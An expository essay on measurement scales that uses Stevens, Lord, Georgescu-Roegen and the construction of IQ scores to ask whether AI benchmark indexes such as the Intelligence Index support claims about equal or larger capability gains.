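# Interval-Scale Measurement of Intelligence and the Scoring of AI Capability

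## Measurement scales and what an interval score claims

On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers always represent equal differences in the thing measured. For example, going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase in temperature as going from 20°C to 30°C. An ordinal scale shows only which of two things has more of an attribute, not how much more. Psychologists have long argued over which kind of scale an intelligence test provides, and the same question now arises for the scores that companies and independent testers publish for AI models.

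It matters because people often compare the sizes of steps. Liberty (2026), in the newsletter essay *Living One Model Ahead*, wrote that AI models improve at some normal rate but that every so often there is "a bigger jump", and gave Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra as examples. Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, counted three turning points for large language models in a year.

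A ranking of the models cannot support either remark. Suppose three successive models score 40, 60 and 78. The first upgrade brought 20 points and the second brought 18, so the first looks like the bigger advance. Squaring the scores gives 1,600, 3,600 and 6,084, which keeps the models in the same order, but the upgrades are now 2,000 and 2,484 points, so the second looks bigger. If the original scores showed only the order of the models, the squared scores are equally valid, and neither list can settle which upgrade was larger. Inflection points, taken literally, have the same problem, because stretching part of the vertical axis can add a bend to a curve or remove one.

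Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, announced version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, and the top "open weights" model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, or soon will be able to) was Kimi K3.1 Pro with 46. The company reported that the open-weights gap had widened from 3 points to 12. This means that open models have fallen further behind in ability only if a point is worth the same amount everywhere on the index. If the 3 comes from the old index, a point must also be worth the same in both versions, and the new version dropped three tests, added two and upgraded three more. Calling one jump in ability bigger than another requires only that differences in ability can be ordered, while calling a gap four times as large requires an interval scale. A ranking of models establishes neither an order among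 those differences nor an interval scale.

Such an index is made up of benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI models. The score is the number that the rule produces. Terminal-Bench-Science, one of the additions to the index, consists of 70 scientific research tasks that a model works through in a computer terminal. A construct is an attribute that people infer from behaviour because they can't observe it directly, as a teacher infers mathematical ability from exam answers. Intelligence is a construct, and Perrier (2025) points out in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that most of what people want to know about AI is too. No instrument directly measures capability or potential risk, so researchers rely on indirect indicators such as benchmark results.

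### Stevens's four scales

The standard vocabulary for measurement scales came out of a dispute over measuring sensation, particularly loudness. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee of physical scientists and psychologists to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its 19 members debated for seven years and could not agree on what "measurement" meant. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, whose loudness scale had been the committee's test case, proposed a way to resolve this disagreement in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He defined measurement broadly, as "the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules". Different rules produce different kinds of scale, which are distinguished by their admissible transformations, the changes that preserve everything the numbers represent.

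| Scale | What someone must be able to establish | Admissible transformations | Statistics it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are the same | Any one-to-one swap of labels | Number of cases, mode | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Which of two things has more | Any monotone increasing change, which keeps the order but may stretch or shrink the gaps | Median, percentiles | Hardness of minerals |
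| Interval | Whether two differences are equal | x to ax + b, with a positive | Mean, standard deviation | Celsius, Fahrenheit, calendar dates |
| Ratio | Whether two ratios are equal | x to ax, with a positive | Coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) | Length, weight |

Each scale in the table adds to the requirements of the scales above it and allows fewer changes to the numbers. For an interval scale, one must be able to establish sameness, order and equality of differences. Only the zero point and the size of the unit can then be chosen freely.

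The column of statistics follows from the column of transformations. Any change that preserves order leaves the same person at a group's median, but the mean's position can shift. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, a note on the measurement site rasch.org, retells an example by the theorist Roberts in which two groups of three people are rated on a five-point scale. One group gets 4, 4 and 4, and the other gets 5, 4 and 1, so the means are 4 and 3.33. If the ratings are only ordinal, the top category can be relabelled from 5 to 10. The means are then 4 and 5, so the second group has the higher mean, while both medians remain 4.

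This gives a test for individual statements. A statement about measured things is meaningful, in the technical sense, if its truth does not change under any admissible transformation of the scale. Temperature shows what passes and what fails. Divide 20°C by 10°C and the answer is 2. The same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 divided by 50 is 1.36. Nothing about the weather has changed, so "twice as hot" was a fact about where Anders Celsius's successors put the zero. (On the Kelvin scale, which has a true zero, the ratio is about 1.04.)

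Differences behave better. Let a room warm from 10°C to 20°C and then to 40°C. The later rise is 20 degrees and the earlier one 10, a ratio of 2. In Fahrenheit the readings are 50, 68 and 104, the rises are 18 and 36, and the ratio is 2 again. It has to be, because in

[(ax₃ + b) − (ax₂ + b)] / [(ax₂ + b) − (ax₁ + b)] = (x₃ − x₂) / (x₂ − x₁)

the b drops out by subtraction and the a by division. "The later rise was bigger" is therefore meaningful on an interval scale. On an ordinal scale it is not, for the reason that squaring the three models' scores brought out.

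Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal and added that they "try to approximate interval scales". He wrote that, strictly speaking, nobody should compute means and standard deviations from them, and that such figures are in error to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. But he conceded that the practice often led to fruitful results and saw no good purpose in outlawing it. He seems to have remained undecided. In his 1959 classification, which *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces, raw scores are ordinal, and standard scores (scores re-expressed by their distance from the group's average) are listed as interval with a question mark.

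### What representational theory adds

A definition of measurement that allows any rule for assigning numbers will allow silly ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Stevens regarded scales as formal schemes that scientists adopt because they are useful for describing data, and he resisted the requirement that relations among the numbers match relations among the things measured. Representational measurement theory, which the philosopher Patrick Suppes and others developed from the 1950s on, restores that requirement. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, divide the work into two problems. The existence problem is whether any assignment of numbers reproduces a given set of observable relations among objects. The uniqueness problem is how many different assignments would do so equally well.

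Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, illustrates this with rigid rods. Laying rods side by side shows which is longer, but many sets of numbers preserve that order. Three rods could be assigned 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 50 and 51. Rods can also be placed end to end, and we can require the number for the combined rod to be the sum of the numbers for its parts. If two copies of rod A together are exactly as long as rod B, then B must get twice A's number, which may rule out 1, 50 and 51. Theorists have proved that if the rods satisfy a short list of conditions, an additive assignment exists and is unique except for the choice of unit. Among these conditions are that the order of joining makes no difference, that adding the same rod to both sides never reverses a comparison, and that enough copies of a short rod will be longer than any long one. So length is a ratio scale because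 of how rods behave, which is an empirical finding that could have turned out otherwise.

Perrier would begin the same way for AI, replacing the relation "is not shorter than" among rods with "is at least as capable as" among systems. Even an ordinal scale requires this relation to meet two conditions, which together establish only an order. The relation must be transitive, so that if A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A is at least as capable as C. It must also be connected, so that for any two systems A and B, either A is at least as capable as B or B is at least as capable as A. This second condition is doubtful when each of two systems beats the other at different work.

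An interval scale needs a procedure that does for differences what laying rods end to end does for length. The procedure must show that the gap between A and B equals the gap between C and D without subtracting their scores, because its result is supposed to justify those scores. The physicist Norman Campbell held that psychology had no such procedure for sensations. Later theorists showed that his requirement was too strict, since equal steps can also be established from the way two attributes combine to produce a joint effect (additive conjoint measurement). This widens the choice of evidence, but an interval claim still needs some evidence that the steps are equal.

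### The dispute over permissible statistics

Statisticians were less interested in the axioms than in the rules about which calculations they could do. The most famous protest against those rules is a two-page joke, Lord's (1953) *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers*. In it, Professor X teaches his students that test scores are ordinal and so may not be averaged, but he averages them himself behind a locked door. Guilt drives him into retirement. The university gives him the concession to sell shirt numbers to its football teams from a vending machine, with a stock of 100 quadrillion two-digit cloth numbers. The first-year team buys 1,600 of them and comes back angry because the second-years are laughing at how low the numbers are.

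A statistician calculates the mean of the professor's entire stock of shirt numbers, 54.3, and the standard deviation, 16. The first-years' numbers have a mean of 50.3, which is 4 lower, or a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying that quarter by 40, the square root of the sample size of 1,600, gives a test statistic of 10. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, a random sample produces a value that extreme less than once in a hundred times. When the professor objects that shirt numbers aren't even ordinal, the statistician replies, "The numbers don't know that." The professor draws more than a billion samples to check, and two of them are as extreme as the first-years'. A calculation forbidden for nominal numbers has shown that somebody tampered with the machine.

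Forty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson (1993) built a general case on that story and others in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*. Their best example is a raffle at a statisticians' reception, with tickets numbered in order of arrival. The winning ticket was 126. One guest compared it with her own, which treats the number as a name. She then looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which treats it as a count. Another guest, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early, which uses only the order. With data on how fast people came in, he could have used the 70-ticket difference to estimate how much longer he should have waited. Velleman and Wilkinson therefore argued that the scale type depends on the question and background knowledge, and can't be determined from the data alone. They also noted that some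 ordinary data fit none of the four types. Percentages, the form many benchmark scores take, are one example because they are bounded at 0 and 100, so even their zero point can't be shifted.

*On the Statistical Mistreatment of Index Numbers* (Bennett, 1954) identifies the weak point in the football numbers example. If arbitrary symbols replace the numerals on the shirts, the audience can still tell the players apart, but the statistician can no longer begin his calculation. The calculation must therefore have used something other than the players' identities.

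Zand Scholten and Borsboom (2009), in *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers*, show that the statistician's conclusion is about the vending machine, specifically how biased it is towards low numbers. Machines can differ in the amount of this bias, and drawing from two machines in turn gives a mean halfway between their means. Zand Scholten and Borsboom prove that combining machines in this way satisfies the axioms for an interval scale, with the mean as its measure. The statistician therefore used an interval statistic to answer a question about an interval property, as Stevens required, and the answer gave no information about the football players.

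That seems right, and it means the restriction applies to the conclusion rather than the calculation. Anyone may average any numbers, but problems arise when they use the result to make a claim about a property that the numbers only rank. Zand Scholten and Borsboom give the example of a mathematics test that only ranks children. Boys may score significantly higher than girls on the original scores, but the difference may vanish when someone squares the scores, and there is no reason to prefer one set to the other. They report that Lord, in a rarely cited 1954 follow-up, granted that anyone who wants a conclusion about an ordinal property to hold whatever scale was used should use methods that rely only on order.

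The two camps are closer than their tone suggests, because both leave the analyst to defend the same assumption about the data's scale type. Velleman and Wilkinson tell analysts to explore freely and, once they have a conclusion, to check whether the data can reasonably be expected to have the scale it requires. Zand Scholten and Borsboom want analysts to commit to a scale type earlier and support it with plausible arguments, though they admit that firm proof is almost never possible and that insisting on it would bring psychology to a halt.

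Computer scientists have revived this argument over how to evaluate search engines. Evaluators give each kind of results page a number for its quality and then average over many searches. Critics object that these numbers do not form an interval scale. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) defends the averages, provided that evaluators give an argument connecting each category of page to its number. This defence is fair but limited, because it depends entirely on that argument.

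### From score to ability

The connection between an AI benchmark score and the ability of interest has two links, one from the score to the thing tested and one from the thing tested to the ability. Zand Scholten and Borsboom warn that researchers easily lose sight of the difference between the property they measure and the property they want to draw a conclusion about. With AI scores, the two properties often have the same name.

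Suppose a model completes 35 of the 70 tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science, its successor completes 42, and the next model completes 49. Counted in completed tasks, the two upgrades are equal, at seven tasks each. But the tasks are meant to measure a broader skill at this sort of scientific work in a terminal, and whether both upgrades improved that skill by the same amount depends on which tasks the models gained. Completing seven tasks that had been just out of reach is not obviously the same improvement as completing seven that needed a new way of working.

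The other link, from terminal work to scientific ability or intelligence, is less direct, though these are what most readers want to know about. A model might get better at handling the terminal without reasoning any better. Its reasoning might also improve twice by the same amount, but help its terminal work a lot the first time and hardly at all the second, because something else had become the bottleneck. People use proxies when the variable they want is expensive to measure or hard to define. Hand argues that even a well-defined, statistically sound and precise proxy may distort the original objective when it is used to guide decisions. His examples are school league tables and the ratings of research in British universities.

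Equal differences in score represent equal differences in ability if the link from score to the thing tested and the link from the thing tested to ability are both linear. If the thing tested equals ax + b, where x is the score, and ability equals c times the thing tested plus d, then ability equals acx + (bc + d), which is also linear in x. If one link is linear and the other only preserves order, the combined relationship only preserves order too, however good the measurement is at the linear end. Two nonlinear links could cancel each other out, but someone would have to show that they do.

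## Georgescu-Roegen's condition that what is counted stay the same in kind

A score can be linear in ability only if ability itself comes in equal steps. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued that a thing can come in equal steps only if it stays the same in kind while its amount changes, a condition called qualitative invariance here. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds, and it is a good starting point for anyone who doubts that intelligence has an interval scale.

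Tubaro (2020) writes in *A Tale of Two Destinies* that people mostly remember Georgescu-Roegen (1906–1994) for his work on natural resources and growth, but that he spent the first decades of his career on production and on utility theory. Utility, the satisfaction a person gets from goods, gave economists their own measurement problem. People can say which of two baskets they prefer, but it is much less clear that they can say by how much. Georgescu-Roegen had a doctorate in statistics and had worked in London with the statistician Karl Pearson, so he had no distaste for numbers when he took up the question.

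### Pooling and taking away

Georgescu-Roegen's fullest discussion is an essay from 1966, reprinted posthumously in English and Romanian as *Unele elemente de orientare în știința economică* (Georgescu-Roegen, 2009). He uses the word "cardinal" for the kind of measure that people apply to quantities such as weight, which corresponds roughly to Stevens's ratio scale. His examples are counting pills by moving them one at a time from palm to jar, measuring the water in a reservoir by emptying it pail by pail, and weighing a heap of flour on a balance. In each case, a person can add any portion to any other and take it away again, and it makes no difference which portion it was. He called this "indifferent subsumption and subtraction". We can count ten pails of water because the tenth is the same sort of thing as the first.

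Georgescu-Roegen holds that addition on paper is irrelevant to measurement unless it matches an operation on the things themselves. A glass of water and a cup of water can be poured into a jug to make more water, and poured back out, which justifies adding the two amounts. The historical dates 1066 and 1492 correctly sum to 2558, but the dates themselves do not combine into a third date.

He also insisted that the idea of quantity came late. Before anyone thought of weighing wheat, somebody must have noticed that one pile was greater than another. People ranked things as colder or hotter, or as more or less friendly, long before they had numbers for these attributes. Before people can measure an attribute, they have to recognise it and then learn to ignore every other difference between the things that have it. That was quick for two heaps of wheat, but it took what he called an immense time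 for weight, because wheat, iron and water all have it.

Land is only partly the same in kind. People buy and sell it by the acre because soil is often alike over large areas. Where the soil varies, the acres can still be added up, but a fertile acre earns a higher rent. Benchmark tasks seem similar. The count of completed tasks is sound, but the tasks may differ in how much ability they require, as acres differ in fertility.

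Georgescu-Roegen also distinguished between adding things in reality and adding them in the books. If two lumps of matter turn into energy, one larger lump could replace both, so the two processes merge into a larger process of the same kind. When an accountant consolidates the balance sheets of several firms, only the figures merge, and the firms stay separate. Some things, such as his examples of an elephant and Harvard University, do not divide or merge in reality. An AI model seems to belong with the firms. Ten copies working separately produce ten times as many answers, but that is a sum in the books and gives no reason to say that anything has become ten times as intelligent.

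### When only the differences add up

Two minds can't be combined like two volumes of water, but this shows only that intelligence has no ratio scale, not that it fails the test. Temperatures can't be added either. Mixing two buckets of water at 20°C produces more water at 20°C.

Georgescu-Roegen described variables whose differences can be added but whose levels cannot, and placed them between cardinal measures and rankings. He called this property "weak cardinality", which is what defines an interval scale. His examples are temperature and calendar time. The years 1990 and 2000 cannot be added to give another year, but the ten years between them and the ten years that followed add up to twenty.

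So AI scores need to meet a weaker condition than the one water satisfies. Levels of ability can differ in kind to any degree, as long as the gains between them are alike in kind. If one model rises from 40 to 50 and another from 70 to 80, the two gains must be the same sort of thing, so that one could stand in for the other as one decade can for another. A critic who says that a brilliant mathematician is not simply a schoolchild with more of something is comparing levels, and would still need to show that the gains differ in kind.

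### The qualitative residual

People assign numbers to many attributes that do not meet even this weaker condition. Georgescu-Roegen called these attributes quantified qualities, and he argued that the quality remains in the formulas as a "qualitative residual."

Georgescu-Roegen found his evidence in the study of materials. When a beam is loaded one pound at a time, the pounds are equal causes, because any pound could replace any other, but each bends the beam by a different amount. He explained that the beam's deformation changes in kind as it proceeds, so the hundredth degree of bending is not the same kind of thing as the first. Where cause and effect are both truly cardinal and nothing comes between them, he expected a proportional law, as when twice the force gives a body twice the acceleration. He held that quality appears in an equation as a curve where one might have expected a straight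 line. Hooke's law, which makes stress proportional to strain in an elastic body, is an apparent exception, but he answered that it holds only over a limited range and is a rule of thumb even there.

Georgescu-Roegen objected to straightening a curve by rescaling one axis and treating the new numbers as the true measure, as the economist Joan Robinson had tried to do for the efficiency of labour. He argued that the rescaling has to be done again for every situation. If a skilled worker counts as two ordinary workers when ploughing but as one and a third when keeping accounts, output can be made proportional to "efficiency units" in either job, but each job needs different units. He thought that this amounted to having no measure. He added that many such curves rise to a peak and then collapse, as when a beam breaks, and no order-preserving change of scale can straighten them.

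This is a good objection, but one of his own examples counts against the use he makes of it. He cites the relativistic rule for adding velocities, which he credits to the physicist H. A. Lorentz. If a craft moves at speed v and launches a second craft at speed v relative to itself, and so on for n launches in the same direction, the last one moves at

V = c[(c + v)ⁿ − (c − v)ⁿ] / [(c + v)ⁿ + (c − v)ⁿ]

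where c is the speed of light. Let each launch add half the speed of light. The first craft moves at 0.5c, the second at 0.8c and the third at about 0.93c, so identical launches add 0.5, 0.3 and 0.13. He took this to mean that velocity, which physicists had believed to be cardinal, is not.

Now work out (c + V)/(c − V) for the three craft. The answers are 3, 9 and 27. Each launch multiplies the figure by three, so its logarithm rises by the same amount every time. This is no accident of the numbers chosen, since the formula rearranges to

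(c + V)/(c − V) = [(c + v)/(c − v)]ⁿ

for any v and any n. Physicists call the rescaled quantity rapidity, and for motion along a line it adds up exactly. One change of scale straightens every case at once, which is what he said could not be done for efficiency.

A bend in a curve is therefore poor evidence of a change in kind, since it may only reflect an awkward choice of scale. The argument still supports requiring a single rescaling to work in every situation, which is close to what additive conjoint measurement requires. For a benchmark, one transformation of the scores would have to make equal gains have equal effects on coding, mathematics and whatever else the ability is supposed to help with. Joan Robinson's problem would arise again if coding and mathematics needed different transformations.

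### Concepts with sharp edges and concepts without

Georgescu-Roegen had a more general reason, based on the nature of concepts, for thinking that human attributes would be hard to express in numbers. He called some concepts arithmomorphic, or number-shaped, because they are as separate from one another as numbers are. π is distinct from 3.141592653589793, however close the two are, and nothing is both a circle and a square.

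He called a concept dialectical if it overlaps with its opposite. A nation at some point in its history may be both a democracy and not a democracy, and there is an age at which a man is both young and old. He called the area between the clear cases a penumbra, and it has no sharp edges either. If it did, we could sort countries into "democracy", "not a democracy" and "in between", and the concept would be arithmomorphic.

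A perfect ruler would settle whether a figure drawn on paper is really a square, but no instrument would settle whether a particular country is a democracy, because the difficulty lies in the idea and not in the measurement. Georgescu-Roegen did not think this made the idea useless. Most cases are clear, and he thought science could not do without such concepts, including "species" and "probability". *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (Georgescu-Roegen, 1971) gives "being reasonable" as an example of a dialectical quality, which is about as near to intelligence as his examples come.

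But a vague word can still refer to something measurable. "Tall" overlaps with "not tall" for many people, yet height is measured on a ratio scale. "Hot" is also vague, yet thermometers measure temperature. Replacing these words with exact quantities worked because each had only one serious candidate for what to measure. "Democracy" has many, such as fair elections, free courts and a free press, and a country can gain on one while it loses on another. A fair question is whether "intelligence" is more like "tall" or more like "democracy", and calling it "dialectical" does not settle that.

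The philosopher F. P. Ramsey had hoped that somebody would invent an instrument for reading off utility. In Ramsey's favour, Georgescu-Roegen observed that a computer could display a person's IQ a fraction of a second after the person answered a series of true-or-false questions by pressing buttons. Anyone satisfied that IQ measures intelligence would then have an instrument for measuring intelligence, but whether IQ does so is the point in dispute. On the other side, he cited the hardness of materials, which physicists could still only rank, and entropy, for which nobody had even suggested a meter.

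### The ordinalist fallacy

Georgescu-Roegen used the term "ordinalist fallacy" for the common belief that anything with a "more" and a "less" is necessarily a linear continuum.

The standard counterexample is a hierarchy of wants. Suppose a buyer cares about food first and lets music decide only between options with equal food. She can compare any two options, so her ranking is complete. If numbers represented her ranking, the options with a given amount of food, differing only in music, would need their own stretch of the number line, and the stretches for different amounts of food could not overlap. Every stretch contains at least one fraction, so there can be no more stretches than fractions. But the fractions can be listed one after another, while the possible amounts of food, if food varies continuously, cannot. There are therefore more amounts of food than stretches, so no set of real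 numbers can reproduce her ranking.

Mayumi, an economist who has developed several of these arguments, relates this to the reservoir, whose water can be measured with a pail only if removing a finite number of pailfuls would empty it. The buyer's preferences fail this test because no amount of music makes up for the smallest loss of food. According to Mayumi, Georgescu-Roegen showed in 1964 that an ordering can pass the test and still be impossible to represent with numbers. Fontini (2005), in *Probability and Uncertainty*, argues that no probabilistic model captures Georgescu-Roegen's account of expectations, and proposes a utility function that ranks considerations in a strict order of priority, as the buyer does.

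A published reply is right on its own terms. Nobody measures food to infinitely many decimal places. If quantities come only in rational numbers (whole numbers and fractions), all the options can go on one list and be numbered one at a time. The first option gets any fraction, and each later one gets a fraction above, below or between those already assigned, depending on its rank. There is always room because there is another fraction between any two, so the fallacy disappears. It is even less of a worry for AI models because there are finitely many of them, and Rizza (2025) points out that every item in a finite preference ranking can take a positive rational number.

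A cardinal measure can also be postulated for a hierarchy of wants, according to the reply, but this claim is much less persuasive. The slotting procedure determines only the order of the options. The sizes of the gaps depend on the sequence in which someone listed them, so they are as arbitrary as the gaps between squared scores. An interval claim about intelligence needs more than a postulate, so the main mistake to avoid is inferring equal steps from a ranking, which using rational numbers does not correct.

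Stevens wrote in a 1958 article that if mental attitudes are beyond the reach of science and measurement, "the game is lost before the first move is made". Georgescu-Roegen replied that the only game lost would be the one called "science is measurement", and asked why a scientist should play no other. Wants, beliefs and expectations drive economic life, and people know them more directly than they know prices. An economist can reason about them correctly without having numbers for them.

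This answers Stevens, who had given a motive for measuring attitudes but no evidence that it can be done. It doesn't show that attitudes can't be measured. For that, Georgescu-Roegen relied on his earlier papers, where he believed he had shown that neither wants nor expectations meet the conditions for any kind of measurement, even ordinal. He praised the conversion of a science into numbers wherever someone can carry it out, but scorned imitations, writing that "mock arithmetization is dangerous if peddled as genuine".

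### Pseudo measures

Georgescu-Roegen calls the imitation a pseudo measure, and his examples are the standard of living, national income and the price level. For one person at one moment, each might be a plain number. To get a figure for a country, a statistician has to average, and there are many ways to do so. Georgescu-Roegen held that a pseudo measure is always some sort of average, and that nobody can say which formula is right or why a somewhat higher or lower figure would not do just as well.

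Uncertainty is the example he worked out most fully, and Mayumi (1997), in *Information, pseudo measures and entropy*, elaborated on his critique. Suppose an event has three possible outcomes with chances p₁, p₂ and p₃. How uncertain is the result? A sensible formula should give its highest value when all the outcomes are equally likely and its lowest when one is certain. Mayumi reports the exact condition under which formulas of a common type behave this way, and a whole family of them meets it. Two members of the family are Shannon entropy, which comes from communications engineering, and one minus the sum of the squared chances:

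H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + p₃²)

| Chances of the three outcomes | Shannon entropy H, in bits | One minus the sum of squares, G |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 0.7, 0.15, 0.15 | 1.18 | 0.465 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.58 | 0.667 |

The two measures rank the middle rows of the table differently. The chances 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 are more uncertain than the other row by entropy (1.18 bits against 1.00), but less uncertain by the sum of squares (0.465 against 0.500). Both calculations are correct, but entropy increases considerably with a possible third outcome, while the sum of squares is more sensitive to how dominant the favourite is. Mayumi notes that such reversals can occur as soon as there are more than two outcomes. A pseudo measure therefore may not even be an ordinal scale of the thing it is named after.

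The other rows are more troubling for interval scales, because the two formulas agree on the order of the cases but not on the relative size of the steps between them. Under both, uncertainty rises from the certain outcome to the even split between two, and rises again to the even split among three. The second rise is 58% as large as the first by entropy, but 33% as large by the sum of squares. Checking that the two indices rank these cases alike therefore doesn't show how big the steps are.

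Each formula measures something definite. Entropy gives the smallest average number of yes-or-no symbols needed to record a long run of such events. One minus the sum of squares is the chance that two independent trials come out differently. An engineer planning storage should use the first, and someone betting on a mismatch should use the second. Problems arise when either of them calls the result "uncertainty" without stating the purpose, and the same could happen with "capability".

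Georgescu-Roegen still thought pseudo measures were useful. Economists had turned from individual tastes to national aggregates, and he thought they were right to, because the aggregates matter more. He described an index, properly used, as "not a fine bullet, but a piece of putty", which covers a blurred target better. But he did not accept exact formulas relating one pseudo measure to another. He was content with a remark such as "average real income rises with the share of industry in the economy", and thought that replacing it with a complicated equation would raise more questions than it answered.

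On that view, "models have become much better at scientific work this year" is an acceptable description, and an index that supports it serves its purpose. But anyone who fits an equation to the index's growth should explain why the index uses this average, since a different one could change the shape of the curve.

### The argument against measuring intelligence

Georgescu-Roegen never wrote out an argument that intelligence has no interval scale, and his remark on IQ is only conditional. But such an argument can be assembled from his text, as follows.

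1. Equal differences in a number measure equal differences in an attribute only if those differences are the same in kind.
2. Intelligence takes different forms in different contexts, so gains in intelligence differ in kind.
3. Nobody can exchange one such gain for another, or name a single rescaling that makes them equal in every context.
4. Any one number for intelligence is therefore an average of unlike things, and no one formula for the average is correct.
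5. So no such number is an interval measure of intelligence.

Premise 1 should be amended to require only that the differences be alike in the respect being measured. A kilogram of wheat and a kilogram of iron differ in kind, but they balance on a scale because their masses are equal. Georgescu-Roegen admitted that sameness resists analysis but said that the concept is workable in most cases. That is reasonable for water but rather optimistic for intelligence. As with any interval claim, the evidence of sameness must also come from outside the score.

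The inference marked by "so" in premise 2 is weak. Heat melts wax, lengthens an iron rod and scalds a hand, and temperature accounts for all three effects even though they have little in common. Intelligence could likewise look quite different in a proof, a negotiation and a repaired pump and still be one attribute, or it could be several attributes that share a name. Only evidence about how its forms go together can tell us which. Georgescu-Roegen did offer a reason to suspect that it does not stay the same in kind. Most properties of water cannot be deduced from those of hydrogen and oxygen, and he believed that this kind of novelty becomes more common as one moves from atoms to living things and societies. If abilities combine in that way, a system that joins two of them may be able to do things that neither would lead anyone to expect, and it would be odd to describe the result as more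 of the same. But the premise states this as a fact, when it is a possibility that still has to be investigated.

The history of physics provides the best objection to the whole argument, by challenging premise 3. Physical quantities were once qualitatively mixed too. Before thermometers, a thoughtful person could have said that the warmth of a fire, of a fever and of a summer afternoon are different in kind, that nobody can exchange one for another, and that no single number could cover them. This reasoning would have been as good as it is for intelligence, but the conclusion would have been false. Georgescu-Roegen himself acknowledges that heat long had no measure and that weight took ages to emerge as a general attribute. These facts also weaken his claim that things people can only rank must differ in quality. He argues that otherwise somebody could combine them physically and measure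 them, but perhaps nobody has found out how yet.

But physicists have not always succeeded, and on his account they had still not made hardness measurable by 1966. Weight and length became measurable because of how objects turned out to behave. On a balance, for example, it makes no difference what an object is made of. So premise 3 is best read as a claim about present knowledge. It holds for intelligence until someone produces an equivalent of the balance, and success in measuring other properties does not provide one.

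Premise 4 follows if the earlier premises hold, but it does not apply to the count of completed tasks, and it does not make every comparison arbitrary. If one model beats another on every component of an index, any weighted average with positive weights will put it ahead. The size of its lead will still depend on the weights, much as the size of the second step in the table depended on the formula.

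The conclusion therefore stands for now because of premise 3, but it could be refuted. Refuting it would require finding a way to rescale test results so that equal gains have equal consequences across different kinds of task, without assuming in advance that the points are equal.

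## Whether IQ scores are interval measures of human intelligence

Psychologists have been assigning numbers to intelligence for more than a century, so if anyone has found a way to measure it in equal units, IQ tests should use it. The regular 15-point steps in IQ scores come from the way test publishers convert people's answers into scores, so they don't by themselves show that each step is an equal difference in intelligence.

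### From answers to an IQ score

An intelligence test contains questions of varying difficulty. As *Binet's Error* describes, test-makers determine how hard a question is from the proportion of people who answer it correctly. On a simple test, a person's raw total is the number of correct answers. The publisher gives the test to a norm group, a large sample that represents people of the same age, and works out what share of the group scores below each total.

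The publisher then assumes that intelligence follows a normal curve, the symmetrical bell shape, and looks up how many standard deviations from the average a person with that rank would be. Multiplying by 15 and adding 100 gives the IQ:

IQ = 100 + 15 × Φ⁻¹(share of the norm group scoring lower)

where Φ⁻¹ is the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve. An invented test of 60 questions might give these results:

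| Raw total | Share of norm group scoring lower | Standard deviations from the average | IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 15.9% | −1 | 85 |
| 38 | 50.0% | 0 | 100 |
| 46 | 84.1% | +1 | 115 |
| 51 | 97.7% | +2 | 130 |

On this test, raising an IQ score from 85 to 100 takes ten more correct answers, while raising it from 115 to 130 takes five. The first increase moves a person past 34% of the norm group, and the second moves them past 14%. Both increases are 15 points only because the scores are fitted to a normal curve, on which each increase is one standard deviation.

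The publisher could have chosen a curve with a long right tail, like the curve of incomes. The formula e^(z/2), where z is the number of standard deviations in the table, produces such a curve. Everyone stays in the same order, but the step from 115 to 130 becomes 2.7 times as large as the step from 85 to 100. The test-takers' answers give no reason to prefer either curve.

Human attributes do not generally follow a normal curve. The heights of adults of one sex roughly do, but body weight is skewed to the right. Researchers know how height is distributed because they already had a way to measure it, and the same is true of weight.

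Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, object that a standard deviation is not a unit of measurement. A unit is a fixed amount of the attribute. The kelvin, for example, was once defined as a fixed fraction of the temperature at which ice, water and steam coexist. A standard deviation describes how much scores vary within a group, so a more varied norm group would make every IQ point larger. Beaujean and colleagues conclude that IQ scores are ordinal "at best". They also claim that a difference in scores near the average represents a smaller change in the attribute than the same difference at the extremes, but nobody can know that without an interval scale.

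The last step rescales the scores to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. This is harmless in itself because it is linear, but it can make scores look more exact than they are. Many subtests have a scale with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. Beaujean and colleagues point out that an 8 on that scale covers everyone from the 21st to the 30th percentile, who would have IQs from 88 to 92. One method of diagnosing learning disabilities uses a cut-off of 90, so an 8 can correspond to an IQ on either side of it.

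### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look as different as defining words and completing visual patterns. The psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904 and explained it by a general factor, g, that contributes to performance on all of them. In the simplest version, a person's score on test j, expressed in standard deviations from the average, is

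xⱼ = λⱼg + eⱼ

where λⱼ, the loading, is how strongly the test depends on g, and eⱼ is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

Psychologists have repeatedly found these positive correlations, which are a good reason to summarise many tests in one number, but they don't prove that g is a single ability. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that the same pattern would appear if each test drew on a different sample from a pool of many small, independent mental elements, because the samples would overlap.

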